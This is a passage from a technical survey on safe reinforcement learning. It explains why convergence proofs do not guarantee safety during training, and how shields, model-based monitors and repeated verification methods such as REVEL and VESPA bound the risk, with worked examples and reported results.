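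Even after the last bad stage, the proof covers only the policies the algorithm outputs. In every stage, the agent takes random actions with a constant nonzero probability while it collects samples, so it can keep crashing long after every policy it outputs is safe when run as a fixed policy.

### Machine-checked convergence

A computer can now check some convergence proofs step by step. In *CertRL*, Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020) used the proof assistant Coq to verify two classic algorithms, value iteration and policy iteration. They call convergence the primary correctness property of a reinforcement learning algorithm.

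Value iteration repeatedly recalculates the value of every state from a known model of the environment. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, 44 passes reduce the error to less than 1% of its original size. This proof applies to every step, but the algorithm starts with the model and takes no actions in the environment, so it does not need to explore and cannot cause a crash.

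In Q-learning, the agent acts while it learns. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved in the proof language Lean that Q-learning converges. One reason to formalize the proof is that published convergence proofs have contained serious errors, some of which their authors later corrected. Zhang's theorem assumes that the agent collects data with one fixed behaviour policy, under which every state-action pair can eventually follow every other. Zhang leaves policies that change during learning, such as ε-greedy, to future work.

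An agent that always acts at random on the fork satisfies these conditions if the environment resets after each episode and the reset sometimes takes an extra step. The extra step is needed because the theorem excludes systems that repeat with a fixed period. The agent's table converges to values under which the best policy never crashes, but the agent keeps crashing in half of its episodes however long it trains. The Lean proof is a correct proof about the learning process, but it proves only that the table converges to the right values.

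### The defence from simulation

These objections to convergence proofs are much weaker if the agent trains entirely in a simulator. A simulated crash harms nobody, resetting is easy, and the agent can try every action as often as the theorem requires. Safety during learning matters little because only the final policy controls a real machine.

Training has to stop at some point, but the theorems don't give a rule for when. Chang and Bansal's algorithm, Quasar, is a version of Q-learning without a discount factor, so it avoids the problem of choosing η. They prove that it converges for environments in which the agent can't put off the end of an episode forever, a class that includes the fork. As written, it stops after an episode in which no estimate changes by more than a small threshold. All estimates start at 0, and a crash is worth 0. If the first episode on the fork ends in a crash,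 no estimate changes, so training stops before the agent has learned anything. This doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, which applies to a run that never stops.

The developer can deal with this by freezing the last policy and model checking it. The model checker then provides the safety proof, and the convergence theorem only gives a reason to expect that the policy will pass.

The simulator also has to match reality closely. As the first section showed, a rounding error in a single transition probability can determine whether an agent ever crashes, so an agent could converge in simulation and still fail in the real environment.

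Retraining weakens the defence further, especially if the agent learns from live experience. The convergence theorem holds for any starting estimates, so it protects an agent that starts from a safe policy no more than one that starts from scratch. Suppose action a in state l has reached the goal in 99% of 10,000 tries, and the agent's estimate is the plain average of these outcomes, as it is with learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The environment then changes so that a always leads to a crash. If the estimate for b is 0.5, the agent will crash about 9,800 times before a's average falls below it. The theorem guarantees that the agent will eventually switch, but it doesn't rule out any of these crashes.

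With a fixed learning rate of 0.9, the agent would switch after one crash, because its estimate for action a would fall from 0.99 to 0.099. But the agent would also switch after one crash in an environment that had not changed, replacing an action that succeeds 99% of the time with one that succeeds half the time.

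## Guarantees that hold whatever policy is learned

Q-learning's convergence theorem requires the agent to try every available action repeatedly, including the ones that cause a crash. A shield changes which actions are available by blocking or replacing any that a model of the environment shows to be unsafe, and the agent can explore freely among the rest. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea into reinforcement learning from work on conventional control programs.

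### Computing a shield

The developer starts with a model of the environment and treats it as an opponent in a game. Wherever chance could lead to several next states, the opponent picks the worst one for the agent. An algorithm then works backwards from the unsafe states:

1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Mark another state as dangerous if, whatever the agent does there, the opponent can move it to a dangerous state.
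3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.
4. In each unmarked state, allow exactly the actions that can lead only to unmarked states.

Game theorists call the unmarked states the winning region, because the agent can stay safe forever from any of them. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) states that the marking takes time proportional to the size of the game graph.

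Because of the repetition in step 3, the shield can block an action several steps before it would lead to a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down well before the edge. Suppose the car can change its speed by at most one at each step and then moves that many squares. At speed 3 with two squares left, it can brake to speed 2 and land on the last square before the edge, but from there it can brake only to speed 1, which takes it over. The first pass marks the last square at speed 2. The second pass marks the earlier state, so the shield blocks any action that would put the car two squares from the edge at speed 3.

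On the fork, the first pass marks only the crash as dangerous. The agent can reach the goal from l by taking action a and from r by taking b, so l, r and s₀ are not dangerous. The shield allows a in l, b in r and either action in s₀.

Developers can connect a shield to an agent in two ways. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent propose any action and replaces it if it is forbidden.

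### Why the policy drops out of the proof

Let W be the winning region and A(s) the set of actions the shield allows in state s. The construction ensures that A(s) is never empty for a state in W, and that an allowed action leads only to states in W. The proof of safety is then a short induction:

- The initial state s₀ is in W.
- If sₜ is in W, the action the agent executes is in A(sₜ), so sₜ₊₁ is also in W.
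- Every state of the run is therefore in W, which contains no unsafe state.

The proof does not use the policy πₖ, the learning rule or the exploration rate, so it holds for a fixed policy, for any sequence of policies and for an agent that chooses at random. It also holds when the policy is updated in the middle of an episode. When policy B replaced policy A in l, the agent took action b and crashed. With the shield, B still proposes b, but the agent executes a and reaches the goal.

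The check described in an earlier section computes the highest crash probability that any policy could have. On the fork, this probability is 1, and it drops to 0 after the shield removes one action in l and one in r.

Shielding also resolves the conflict between convergence and safety during learning. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an environment with a fixed shield is itself an MDP, so an algorithm that converges on MDPs also converges with the shield in place. Q-learning then has to try only the allowed actions infinitely often. The argument does not cover REVEL, which updates its shield as it learns. With a post-shield, the developer must credit the reward to the action the agent executed, not the one it proposed.

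In one of their experiments, a simulated drone had to deliver packages while a second drone flew around the same grid. They built the shield assuming that the second drone would try to cause a collision. The shielded agent never violated the safety requirement during training and learned an efficient route much faster than an unshielded agent. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many violations.

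The proof requires that every transition that can happen in reality is also possible in the model, that the shield receives the correct current state, and that no action bypasses the shield. A shield can keep a drone out of every state labelled "collision", as Könighofer and colleagues note, but it can't correct a vision system that fails to recognise an obstacle.

### When the model is wrong

A shield with a wrong model can make a safe agent unsafe. If the developer confuses l with r on the fork, the shield allows only b in l and only a in r. Policy A, which never crashes without the shield, now crashes in every episode.

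In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer start with a proof, written in a theorem prover, that a simple controller is safe for a given physical model. The controller specifies only which actions are acceptable in each situation, so a learning agent can choose among them. They then derive two monitors from the proof. One checks that each action is among those the proof covers, and the other checks that the system moves as the model predicts.

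As long as the second monitor finds no mismatch, the agent can take only actions proved safe, so its safety does not depend on what it has learned. After a mismatch, the proof no longer applies. The agent may then try other actions, and it learns to return to conditions that the model describes. Fulton and Platzer call this approach justified speculative control.

A monitor may still detect that its model is wrong too late to prevent a collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, the model assumes it can brake at 5 m/s², and the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² for half a second. The car would cover 10.25 metres while accelerating and then need 44.1 metres to stop, so the monitor allows the action if the nearest obstacle is more than 54.35 metres ahead. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 3 m/s², the car needs 66.7 metres to stop even if it brakes immediately. With an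 obstacle 60 metres ahead, the monitor would allow the car to accelerate although a collision is already unavoidable, and it could detect the mismatch only once the car braked.

In later work, Fulton and Platzer let the agent start with several candidate models and discard those that its observations contradict. The agent takes only actions that are safe under all the remaining models, so it stays safe if one of them is correct. In the example, a car with both a dry-road and a wet-road model would accelerate only if it had more than 83.75 metres of clear road.

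Another way to allow for uncertainty is to assume limits on the environment's behaviour and plan for the worst case within them. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) does this for tasks with deadlines, such as a robot that must return to a charger in every training episode. Suppose the charger is 12 metres away, the robot can move at 2 metres per second, and disturbances can slow it by up to 0.5 metres per second. The robot must set off with at least 8 seconds left. If the charger can also move away at up to 0.5 metres per second, the robot must set off with at least 12 seconds left. Until then, the learning algorithm can choose any action. The same method can return the robot to its starting position between episodes. The calculation assumes that the robot can move in any direction at full speed, so it would need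 to be more careful for a car, which has to turn first.

### Learning the model along the way

Cautious RL needs less advance knowledge. In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020) give the agent an initial, possibly wrong, belief about how its actions move it, and let it see which nearby states are unsafe. They compare the agent to a trainee helicopter pilot who lifts off for a few seconds at a time and extends the flights as she gains experience.

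Before each action, the agent looks a few steps ahead and estimates each action's highest probability of leading to an unsafe state. It rules out any action whose estimate reaches a set threshold. Hasanbeig and colleagues call the remaining state-action pairs the safe padding. In an unfamiliar state, the agent may take only the action with the lowest estimated risk, and more actions become available as it revisits that state. After every move, it updates its estimates by counting how often each action led to each state.

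The method was tested on a slippery 20-by-20 grid, where the agent had to cross a bridge between unsafe squares, and on the video game Pacman.

| Task | Training episodes | Failures without padding | Failures with padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid | 500 | 36.48% | 0% |
| Pacman | 20,000 | 52.69% | 10.77% |

On the grid, the padding also reduced the training needed to converge from 500 episodes to 170. In Pacman, a ghost still caught the agent in about 2,150 episodes, a failure rate of 10.77%.

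The induction for a shield does not carry over to this method, because the set of allowed actions depends on estimates. If an action leads to a crash one time in 20, the agent has a 60% chance of seeing ten good outcomes in a row, and it would then estimate the risk as zero under the paper's counting rule. The look-ahead on the grid is only two steps, so it would miss a danger like the cliff if the car needed five steps to stop. The threshold on the grid was 0.82, which permits very risky actions. Hasanbeig and colleagues chose it to suit that grid and recommend a more conservative value for unknown environments. The result on the grid is good evidence that the padding helps, but it does not prove that an agent will never fail elsewhere.

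### Shields that permit some risk

In the game against an opponent, a one-in-a-million accident counts the same as a certain one. When every route carries some risk, this kind of shield may leave the agent with no allowed actions. Researchers have therefore tried to build shields that keep the probability of an accident below a limit.

This is harder than it looks. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent that takes four steps and must keep its total risk at or below 10%. At each step, action A is safe and action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. A natural rule is to allow an action if the agent could still keep its future risk within the limit by acting as safely as possible afterwards. At every step, this rule allows B, since the agent could take A from then on. An agent that takes B all four times has a risk of

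1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

although the shield approved every action. Könighofer and colleagues nevertheless prefer this rule, because the alternatives are often hard to compute or too restrictive.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. Their example amounts to a coin toss that sends the agent to one of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and one that leads to a bad state, and the probability of reaching a bad state must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the bad action only in the first room stays within this limit, and so does a policy that takes it only in the second. But an agent that follows the first policy in the first room and the second policy in the second takes the bad action in both, so it always reaches a bad state.

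The shield's only input is the room the agent is in, so it has no information about what the agent would have done in the other room. To guarantee the limit on risk, it must block the bad action in at least one room, which interferes with a policy that was safe without the shield. A shield therefore can't guarantee a limit on risk without changing what some safe policy does, unless the limit is zero.

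Heck and colleagues construct shields that do guarantee the limit by accounting for what the agent has done so far in the episode. The guarantee covers policies that depend on this history, so it also covers an agent that updates its policy mid-episode. In tests, their cautious version blocked as much as a zero-risk shield. Another version starts out cautious and permits more as it processes examples of the agent's behaviour, but it can need a great many examples. The limit applies to each episode separately, so risk can still add up over a long training run.

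### What a coarse model forbids

A shield's model can be much simpler than the real environment. For a delivery drone, it can leave out the temperature and the destination, which don't affect collisions. Könighofer and colleagues say that leaving out such details has made shields practical for environments with billions of states.

A model that leaves out too much makes the shield useless. Suppose the model of the fork merges l and r into a single state, "middle". To include every real transition, it must then allow both a and b to lead from the middle to either the goal or the crash. The algorithm marks the middle as dangerous and then s₀, since both actions in s₀ lead to the middle. No shield exists for this model, although the fork has perfectly safe policies. The model is correct in the sense that it allows every real transition, but it has lost the distinction between l and r, which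 a shield needs.

Könighofer and colleagues measured a less extreme loss of performance with a drone that could reach its destination by flying between buildings or around them. In each cell, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. A shield that allowed no risk over the next 20 steps made the drone fly around the buildings and lowered its final reward. Shields that allowed up to 3% or 5% risk per decision let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. Those agents learned faster and received more reward than both the zero-risk agent and an agent without a shield, but they had more safety violations during training than the zero-risk agent.

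A developer who finds a shield too restrictive can refine the model or accept some risk. Refining the model preserves the absolute guarantee but takes more knowledge and computing time.

### Removing the shield

The induction applies to the policy and the shield together, not to the policy alone. If training on the fork turned policy A into policy C, which crashes in every episode without a shield, the shielded results would not change.

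The developer can detect the change by counting how often the shield intervenes. Suppose the same frozen policy runs twice with the same random events, once with a post-shield and once without. The two runs are identical until the shield first replaces an action, and up to that point neither has reached an unsafe state. This gives a useful bound for an episode:

P(crash without the shield) ≤ P(at least one intervention with the shield)

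For the policy with p = 0.9 on the fork, both sides equal 18%. In general, the probability of a crash may be well below the intervention rate, because not every blocked action would have led to a crash. If a frozen policy completes 3,000 shielded episodes without an intervention, the developer can be 95% confident that it would crash in fewer than one in a thousand episodes without the shield. The developer has to restart the count after every policy update. This method cannot be used with a pre-shield, because the agent can never propose a forbidden action.

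In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) deliberately train a policy to work without its filter. They use a control barrier function h, which measures how far the robot is from danger and is positive while it is safe. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

For a robot approaching a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, but only at 0.5 metres per second from 0.5 metres away. If the policy outputs a higher speed, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the inequality.

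Training also penalizes any proposed action that breaks the inequality, by an amount that depends on how far the filter had to change the action. The policy can then learn to propose actions that need no correction. Yang and colleagues tested four ways of training a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles, each in 1,000 random environments. The percentages are success rates.

| Training | Filter on in testing | Filter off in testing |
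|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with the filter alone depended on it heavily. When the filter was removed, it did worse than a policy trained without one. A likely reason is that the filter had prevented mistakes the policy would otherwise have learned from.

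The combined method, by contrast, lost only 6.3 percentage points, which supports the claim that the policy had learned much of the safe behaviour. The penalty seems to explain most of this, since the policy trained with the penalty alone did almost as well, and a difference of 0.8 points over 1,000 trials could easily be chance. When the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the gap grew to 4.1 points, which is less likely to be chance. The filter also prevented violations during training, which the penalty alone did not. The researchers then trained a humanoid robot with the combined method, and it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with 30-centimetre steps without a filter.

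None of this proves that the unfiltered policy is safe, and it failed in 73 of the 1,000 simulated environments. The paper's theorem gives a lower bound on h for a controller that satisfies the inequality everywhere. The filter enforces the inequality, but nobody has shown that the trained network satisfies it without the filter. The theorem also concerns a simplified robot whose velocity the controller sets directly, so it doesn't cover the full dynamics of a humanoid. Bound propagation might be able to prove the inequality for a particular network, but the proof would no longer apply once the network was updated.

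### Adding a shield after training

A developer might prefer to train without a shield, which is simpler and faster, and add one at deployment. The deployed agent is then as safe as one trained with the shield, because the induction does not depend on how the agent was trained. But it may perform badly, because the shield can steer it into states it never learned to handle.

*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) analyses this problem for agents that learn by copying a demonstrator. In its example, a driving agent occasionally drifts towards the car in front. Without a safety layer, the agent gets dangerously close and then recovers, as it learned to in training. A safety layer added after training blocks the dangerous approach and sends the agent onto the side strip. It has no experience of driving there, so it stays on the side strip for the rest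 of the trip.

If the agent trains with the safety layer, its total imitation error provably grows at most in proportion to the length of the trip, for a given quality of training. If the layer is added only after training, the error can grow with the square of the length, so doubling the trip can quadruple the error.

The difference was small in tests on recorded motorway traffic. Agents with a safety layer never crashed or left the road, whether or not they had trained with it, while agents without one crashed or left the road in 11% to 22% of trips. Agents trained with the layer followed the human drivers' paths only slightly more closely than those that received it afterwards. The theorem describes the worst case, and the paths were compared over stretches of only four seconds, which left little time for errors to build up.

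### A shield around a language model

The same reasoning works for a language model, although nobody can list the states of a conversation or compute a winning region for it. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to self-evolving agents. In such an agent, a language model called the planner writes a program that calls other models, and training may then change those models' weights.

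Each call to the model has a contract, a condition that its output must satisfy. The program draws up to five outputs from the model, checks each one and returns the first that passes. After a failure, it includes feedback in the next attempt. If all five fail, it runs a fallback, a short conventional program that a verifier has already proved to satisfy the contract. If a call must return a number between two limits, for example, the fallback moves the model's last answer to the nearer limit. If a call must add notes to code without changing the code, the fallback returns the original code.

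The proof has two cases, since the output either passed the check or came from the fallback. The output satisfies the contract in both cases, whatever the model's weights are, whereas another line of work proves safety only for a limited region of parameter values. A verifier then uses the contracts to prove that the whole program meets its specification.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on simulated customer service, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds under company rules. A small language model acting alone broke the rules in 76.3% of retail conversations and 68.4% of airline conversations. Inside the verified program, it broke none, and the share of airline requests it resolved rose from 13.2% to 52.6%. The fallback produced the final output in 21.6% of the airline cases. The fallback alone resolved only 5.4% of requests, so a model that always needed it would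 follow the rules but resolve very few requests.

The model wasn't retrained on the customer service tasks, because the long conversations would have made training too expensive. The clearest test of safety under changing weights used mathematical word problems, for which the model had to write a formula. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0%, with no contract violations before or after. But the contract required only that the formula be well formed, so the roughly one third of answers that were still wrong after training also satisfied it.

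The guarantee assumes that the developer has described the library functions correctly and that the software that translates the verified program into Python preserves its meaning. It covers changes to the weights, but not changes to the program. The verifier has to check each new program the planner writes before the agent can use it, and in 2 of 35 formula-fitting tasks the search ended without a program that passed.

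## Verifying every new policy as training produces it

A shield's safety proof holds after any policy update because the proof doesn't depend on the policy. A proof about the policy itself may not hold after an update, so the developer must either verify the new policy or find a reason to think the old proof still applies. The small change in weights from one update is a poor reason to think so.

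### How much one update changes

In tabular Q-learning, an update changes the estimate for one state and one action, so the policy can change only in that state. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so an update based on one state also changes the outputs for others. Researchers call these side effects churn. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, approximate them with a formula. After an update based on state s, the output for another state s̄ changes by about

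α · k(s̄, s) · δ(s)

Here α is the learning rate, δ(s) is the error that the update corrects, and k(s̄, s) measures how much the same weights influence both outputs. In a table, k is zero for any two different entries.

Suppose a network controls the agent on the fork. Let F(s) be its score for action a minus its score for action b, so the agent is safe only if F(l) is above zero and F(r) is below zero. An update strengthens the correct choice in l by raising F(l) by 0.1. If F(r) was −0.05 and k(r, l) is 80% of k(l, l), F(r) rises by 0.08 to 0.03. The agent now takes action a in r and crashes, although the update used no data about r.

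*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reported the first large measurement of how often a single update changes an agent's preferred action. It studied two agents that learn Atari video games by Q-learning with neural networks, and compared each network with its version one update earlier on states from the agent's stored experience. A single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for one agent and 6% for the other. More than 50 practitioners were asked how many updates it would take to change 10% of states, and their median answer was 1,000. Over the ten million updates of a typical training run, the preferred action changes about a million times in each state.

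Churn continued late in training, at about 5% of states per update, even when the agent's score had stopped changing, so many of these changes must be harmless to the score. But a proof about a policy depends on its exact actions. If safety depends on 20 decisions and each has an independent 10% chance of changing in an update, all 20 stay the same in only 12% of updates.

Schaul and colleagues also found that churn produces much of the agent's exploration. In many games the agent learned well with ε set to zero, because the constant changes in its policy varied its behaviour enough. When they removed most of the churn from its behaviour as well, learning often collapsed. An agent that takes no random actions can therefore still explore by following a rapid succession of new policies, each of which would need its own proof.

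A year later, in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) measured how a single update changes a policy's return, the total reward from an episode. They took 600 policies for simulated robots from three popular algorithms, applied 1,000 alternative updates to each, and ran every updated policy for 1,000 steps. For many policies, up to roughly 10% of the updates cut the return to less than half its most common value. A low return isn't always a safety failure, but here the cause was often physical. In a two-legged walking task, failing policies earned reward at nearly the same rate as successful ones until a sudden misstep ended the episode.

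Later work has reduced these effects without guaranteeing a limit on them. Tang and Berseth found churn in three more algorithms, including PPO, a standard method designed to keep each new policy close to the last. PPO applies its limit only to states in the current batch of data, so the policy can exceed it on other states undetected. They reduced churn, and usually improved returns, by penalising changes on a second batch. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, found that churn gets worse as agents lose their ability to adapt to new tasks. An agent that keeps learning for years after deployment may therefore need new proofs more urgently than a new one.

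*Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, January 2026) is the most recent paper to measure how widely returns vary after an update. With PPO, the standard deviation was 799 points on the walking task Walker2D and 265 on the running task HalfCheetah. The paper's best correction for Walker2D lowered the standard deviation there to 196 but raised it to 413 on HalfCheetah.

### REVEL: verifying a simpler policy

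The direct approach is to run a verifier inside the training loop. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) report in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* that the best tools of the time could not verify a single network from their benchmarks within half an hour. Their method, REVEL, therefore uses a neural network for learning but bases the proof on a symbolic policy, a set of explicit rules that a verifier can check much faster. In their experiments, the symbolic policy divides the states into regions and applies one linear formula in each.

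REVEL also needs a worst-case model, which gives the set P#(s, a) of all states that could follow action a in state s. Using this model, the verifier looks for an inductive invariant φ that contains no unsafe states and so proves g safe. The agent then follows a mixed policy h, which combines g with a neural network f:

h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) lies inside φ, and g(s) otherwise

Suppose a robot on a track must stay between positions 2 and 8. Action u moves it by u, and disturbances can push it up to 0.5 further in either direction. The symbolic policy pulls the robot towards a centre c:

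g(x) = −0.4 (x − c)

With c = 5, a robot anywhere between 2 and 8 ends its next step between 2.7 and 7.3, so the whole interval is an invariant. If the robot is at 7 and the network proposes moving by 0.4, the robot will end up between 6.9 and 7.9, so it takes that action. If the network proposes 0.8, the robot could reach 8.3, so it executes g's action instead and moves back by 0.8.

Training repeats three operations:

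1. Lift: train a network f to imitate g, and combine the two into h.
2. Update: improve f by ordinary gradient updates, leaving g and φ alone.
3. Project: find a new symbolic policy that behaves as much like h as possible and that the verifier can prove safe. This policy and its invariant replace g and φ.

The projection is the difficult part. REVEL splits a region in two and fits a new linear formula in each half. To keep a formula safe while adjusting it, REVEL builds a box of parameter values around the current ones and shrinks the box until the verifier can prove that every value in it is safe. It then adjusts the parameters to improve the imitation, moves the result back into the box if it falls outside, and builds a new box.

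In the robot example, every centre c from 3.25 to 6.75 is safe. If the network has learned to work near position 7, imitation pulls c towards 7, but the projection stops it at 6.75. If the robot is at 7 and its action fails the check, it now moves back by only 0.1 instead of the 0.8 it moved under the first symbolic policy.

### Why the network needs no proof

The argument is the same induction used for shields in the previous section, with φ in place of the winning region. Whatever the network's weights are, an action that passes the check keeps the agent in φ, and so does g's action. REVEL checks only one proposed action in one state, whereas verifying the network would require reasoning about every state at once.

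In the reviews published by NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer worried that the first operation could produce an unsafe network, because a network trained to imitate a safe policy may copy it imperfectly. The copy could be unsafe if it acted alone, but inside h, a bad copy only makes the agent fall back on g more often. The reviewer later described the concern as fully resolved.

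Anderson and colleagues define a learning process as a sequence of policies and require every one of them to be safe in the worst case. This is every-policy safety with a tolerance of zero. The sequence consists of the mixed policies, so the guarantee does not cover the network without its shield. The guarantee does cover exploration, provided that the agent adds any random noise to the network's action before the check.

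### REVEL's results and its fixed model

The ten benchmarks included driving on a road with a speed limit, steering around obstacles and following another car. Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with DDPG, a standard algorithm that received a penalty for violations, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to limit expected violations. DDPG and CPO each violated the safety requirement during training on eight of the ten benchmarks. The table gives the average number of violations per run for six of the benchmarks, and the time REVEL spent on its network and on its shields.

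| Benchmark | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL: network | REVEL: shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 0 | 954 s | 9,401 s |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 962 s | 12,793 s |
| Obstacle in the direct path | 96 | 118.6 | 4,365 s | 21,661 s |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 1,292 s | 113 s |
| Following a car | 4 | 673 | 1,097 s | 56 s |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 4,361 s | 15,892 s |

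The proof rules out violations by REVEL as long as the simulator stays within the worst-case model. Safety did not reduce performance much, since REVEL matched or beat DDPG on seven of the ten benchmarks. On four benchmarks it also outperformed a version that kept its original shield throughout, which is the best evidence that updating the shield is worthwhile. When following a car, the agent with the fixed shield slowed down early, while the REVEL agent closed the gap faster, braked later and still avoided a crash. The final DDPG and CPO policies both hit the car in front.

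All the proofs for a benchmark use the same worst-case model, which Anderson and colleagues built by hand from the physics of the task. They also built the first shield by hand. One of the NeurIPS reviewers called the assumption of a known model very unrealistic for real-world problems, and the paper lists the fixed model as a limitation. Repeated verification does not protect against a mistake in the model, because every new shield inherits the mistake. If disturbances could push the robot on the track by 1.0 instead of 0.5, the shield with c = 6.75 would let the robot leave the safe interval from position 8, and checking that shield again with the same model would not reveal the problem.

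### VESPA: repairing a policy with counterexamples

An agent trained with REVEL needs its shield for as long as it operates. VESPA, a November 2026 method by König and colleagues, is meant to produce a policy that is safe without a shield. It uses a verifier's counterexamples to correct the policy, which is a decision tree. Each branching point compares one state variable with a threshold, and each leaf specifies an action, so the tree divides the state space into boxes with a single action in each.

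This makes reachability analysis fairly simple. Suppose a robot starts between positions 4 and 6 and must never go above 8. Its tree has one threshold, and moves the robot forward by 1 at or below 7.5 and back by 1 above it. After one step the robot is between 5 and 7, and after two steps it is between 6 and 8. The threshold now splits this range, so positions above 7.5 move back to between 6.5 and 7, while the rest move forward to between 7 and 8.5. The verifier has proved the first two steps safe and found a violation on the third.

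Starting training from a state above 8 is useless because the failure has already happened, so VESPA traces the violation back through the recorded actions. One step earlier, the robot was between 7 and 7.5, where it should have moved back. VESPA starts half of the new training episodes in regions like this and the other half in ordinary starting states, so that training doesn't undo what the policy already does well. If training lowers the threshold to 7, the robot can never go above 8, and a second verification succeeds.

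König and colleagues tested VESPA on two standard tasks. A cart had to keep a pole balanced for 200 steps, and a car had to reach the top of a hill within 200 steps. Reaching a goal is normally a liveness property, but the deadline makes it a safety property, because nothing that happens later can undo a missed deadline. For comparison, they ran the same loop without counterexamples, starting every episode in an ordinary state.

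| | Before | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole: mean number of verified steps | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Pole: mean return (maximum 500) | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Hill: runs that ended with a proof | – | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |

On the hill task, most of the benefit came from the loop of training and checking, and the difference of seven runs could be due to chance. The counterexamples had a clearer effect on the pole task. After three rounds, the policy trained with them had more verified steps than the one trained without them in 26 of 48 pairs and fewer in 5. But no policy passed verification for all 200 steps, and 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples ended because the verifier ran out of memory.

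### Which policies act before the verdict

Each round of VESPA trains the policy with PPO for 100,000 environment steps and then verifies the result. The settings for the pole task imply about 11,000 gradient steps per round, so the verifier checks roughly one policy in 11,000. The others choose actions without being verified. Many of them also start in states the verifier has identified as leading to a violation, so failures are expected during training.

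All of this takes place in a simulator. VESPA discards a candidate that verifies worse than the current policy, but one that makes progress can become the current policy while it is still unsafe. A run that ends with a proof therefore establishes final-policy safety for 200 steps, but not every-policy safety. REVEL proves each policy safe before that policy acts.

A developer can still use VESPA to update a deployed agent safely. The old, verified policy controls the real machine while candidates train in the simulator, and a candidate replaces it only after a "safe" verdict. Every-policy safety then holds for the sequence of deployed policies, though not for the sequence of trained ones. The real machine's learning run is also safe for episodes of up to 200 steps if the simulator is accurate and the developer replaces policies only between episodes and adds no exploration. This works only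 if the agent can learn what it needs from a simulator, because live experience has to come from a verified policy.

### The cost of repeated verification

The total verification time is the time per check multiplied by the number of checks. At one second each, checking all ten million updates of an Atari agent would take 116 days. VESPA's median check on the pole task took 180 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, so verifying after every gradient step would add about 23 days to a single round. VESPA and REVEL avoid this by checking rarely. VESPA ran at most 11 rounds on the pole task and 5 on the hill task, where a check took 23 seconds. REVEL computed five new shields in each training run. Computing them still took 87% of its training time on average, excluding the two benchmarks with the simplest safety requirements. On a two-dimensional version of the noisy road, each shield took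 about 85 minutes.

Testing each new policy would take less computation than verifying it, but would be a much weaker check. König and colleagues describe a decision tree for the pole task that had a nearly perfect average return and failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01% chance of finding one of these failures. Anderson and colleagues suggest incremental verification as a better way to save time, since it would reuse the parts of an old proof that an update leaves intact. It would save the most when updates change few actions, and the churn measurements suggest that ordinary deep networks are poor candidates. Simpler policies may suit it better, since Schaul and colleagues found that churn dropped sharply when they replaced a deep network with a linear function.

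Both methods restrict the kind of policy they verify. Small decision trees and piecewise linear rules work for a cart or a car with a few state variables, but the number of regions can grow quickly as variables are added. A NeurIPS reviewer raised this concern about REVEL's shields, and VESPA's memory problems on a task with only four variables suggest the concern is serious. The restriction limits REVEL less, because a full neural network chooses the action whenever its choice passes the check. But a crude shield has a small invariant, so the network's actions fail the check more often.

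A repair loop may also never finish. Suppose episodes on the fork can start in l or r, and the policy class is so simple that the agent must take the same action everywhere. The verifier finds a crash from l under action b, so training switches the policy to a. The verifier then finds a crash from r, and training switches it back. No policy in this class is safe, but the loop keeps producing counterexamples without ever establishing that. Even if a safe policy exists, VESPA does not guarantee that PPO will find it. On the hill task, 7 of the 60 runs reached their limit of five rounds without a proof.

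A verifier is sometimes too imprecise to prove that a safe policy is safe. VESPA's boxes, like those in bound propagation, can be too large, so an "unsafe" verdict may be wrong, and training on such false counterexamples wastes effort correcting mistakes the policy doesn't make. This imprecision had little effect on the hill task. König and colleagues simulated episodes from the starting regions that the verifier could not prove safe, and 98.6% of these regions contained a real failure. On the pole task, they divided the starting states that led to the first violation into 16 smaller boxes, and the verifier could then prove more steps safe in 16 of 21 cases.

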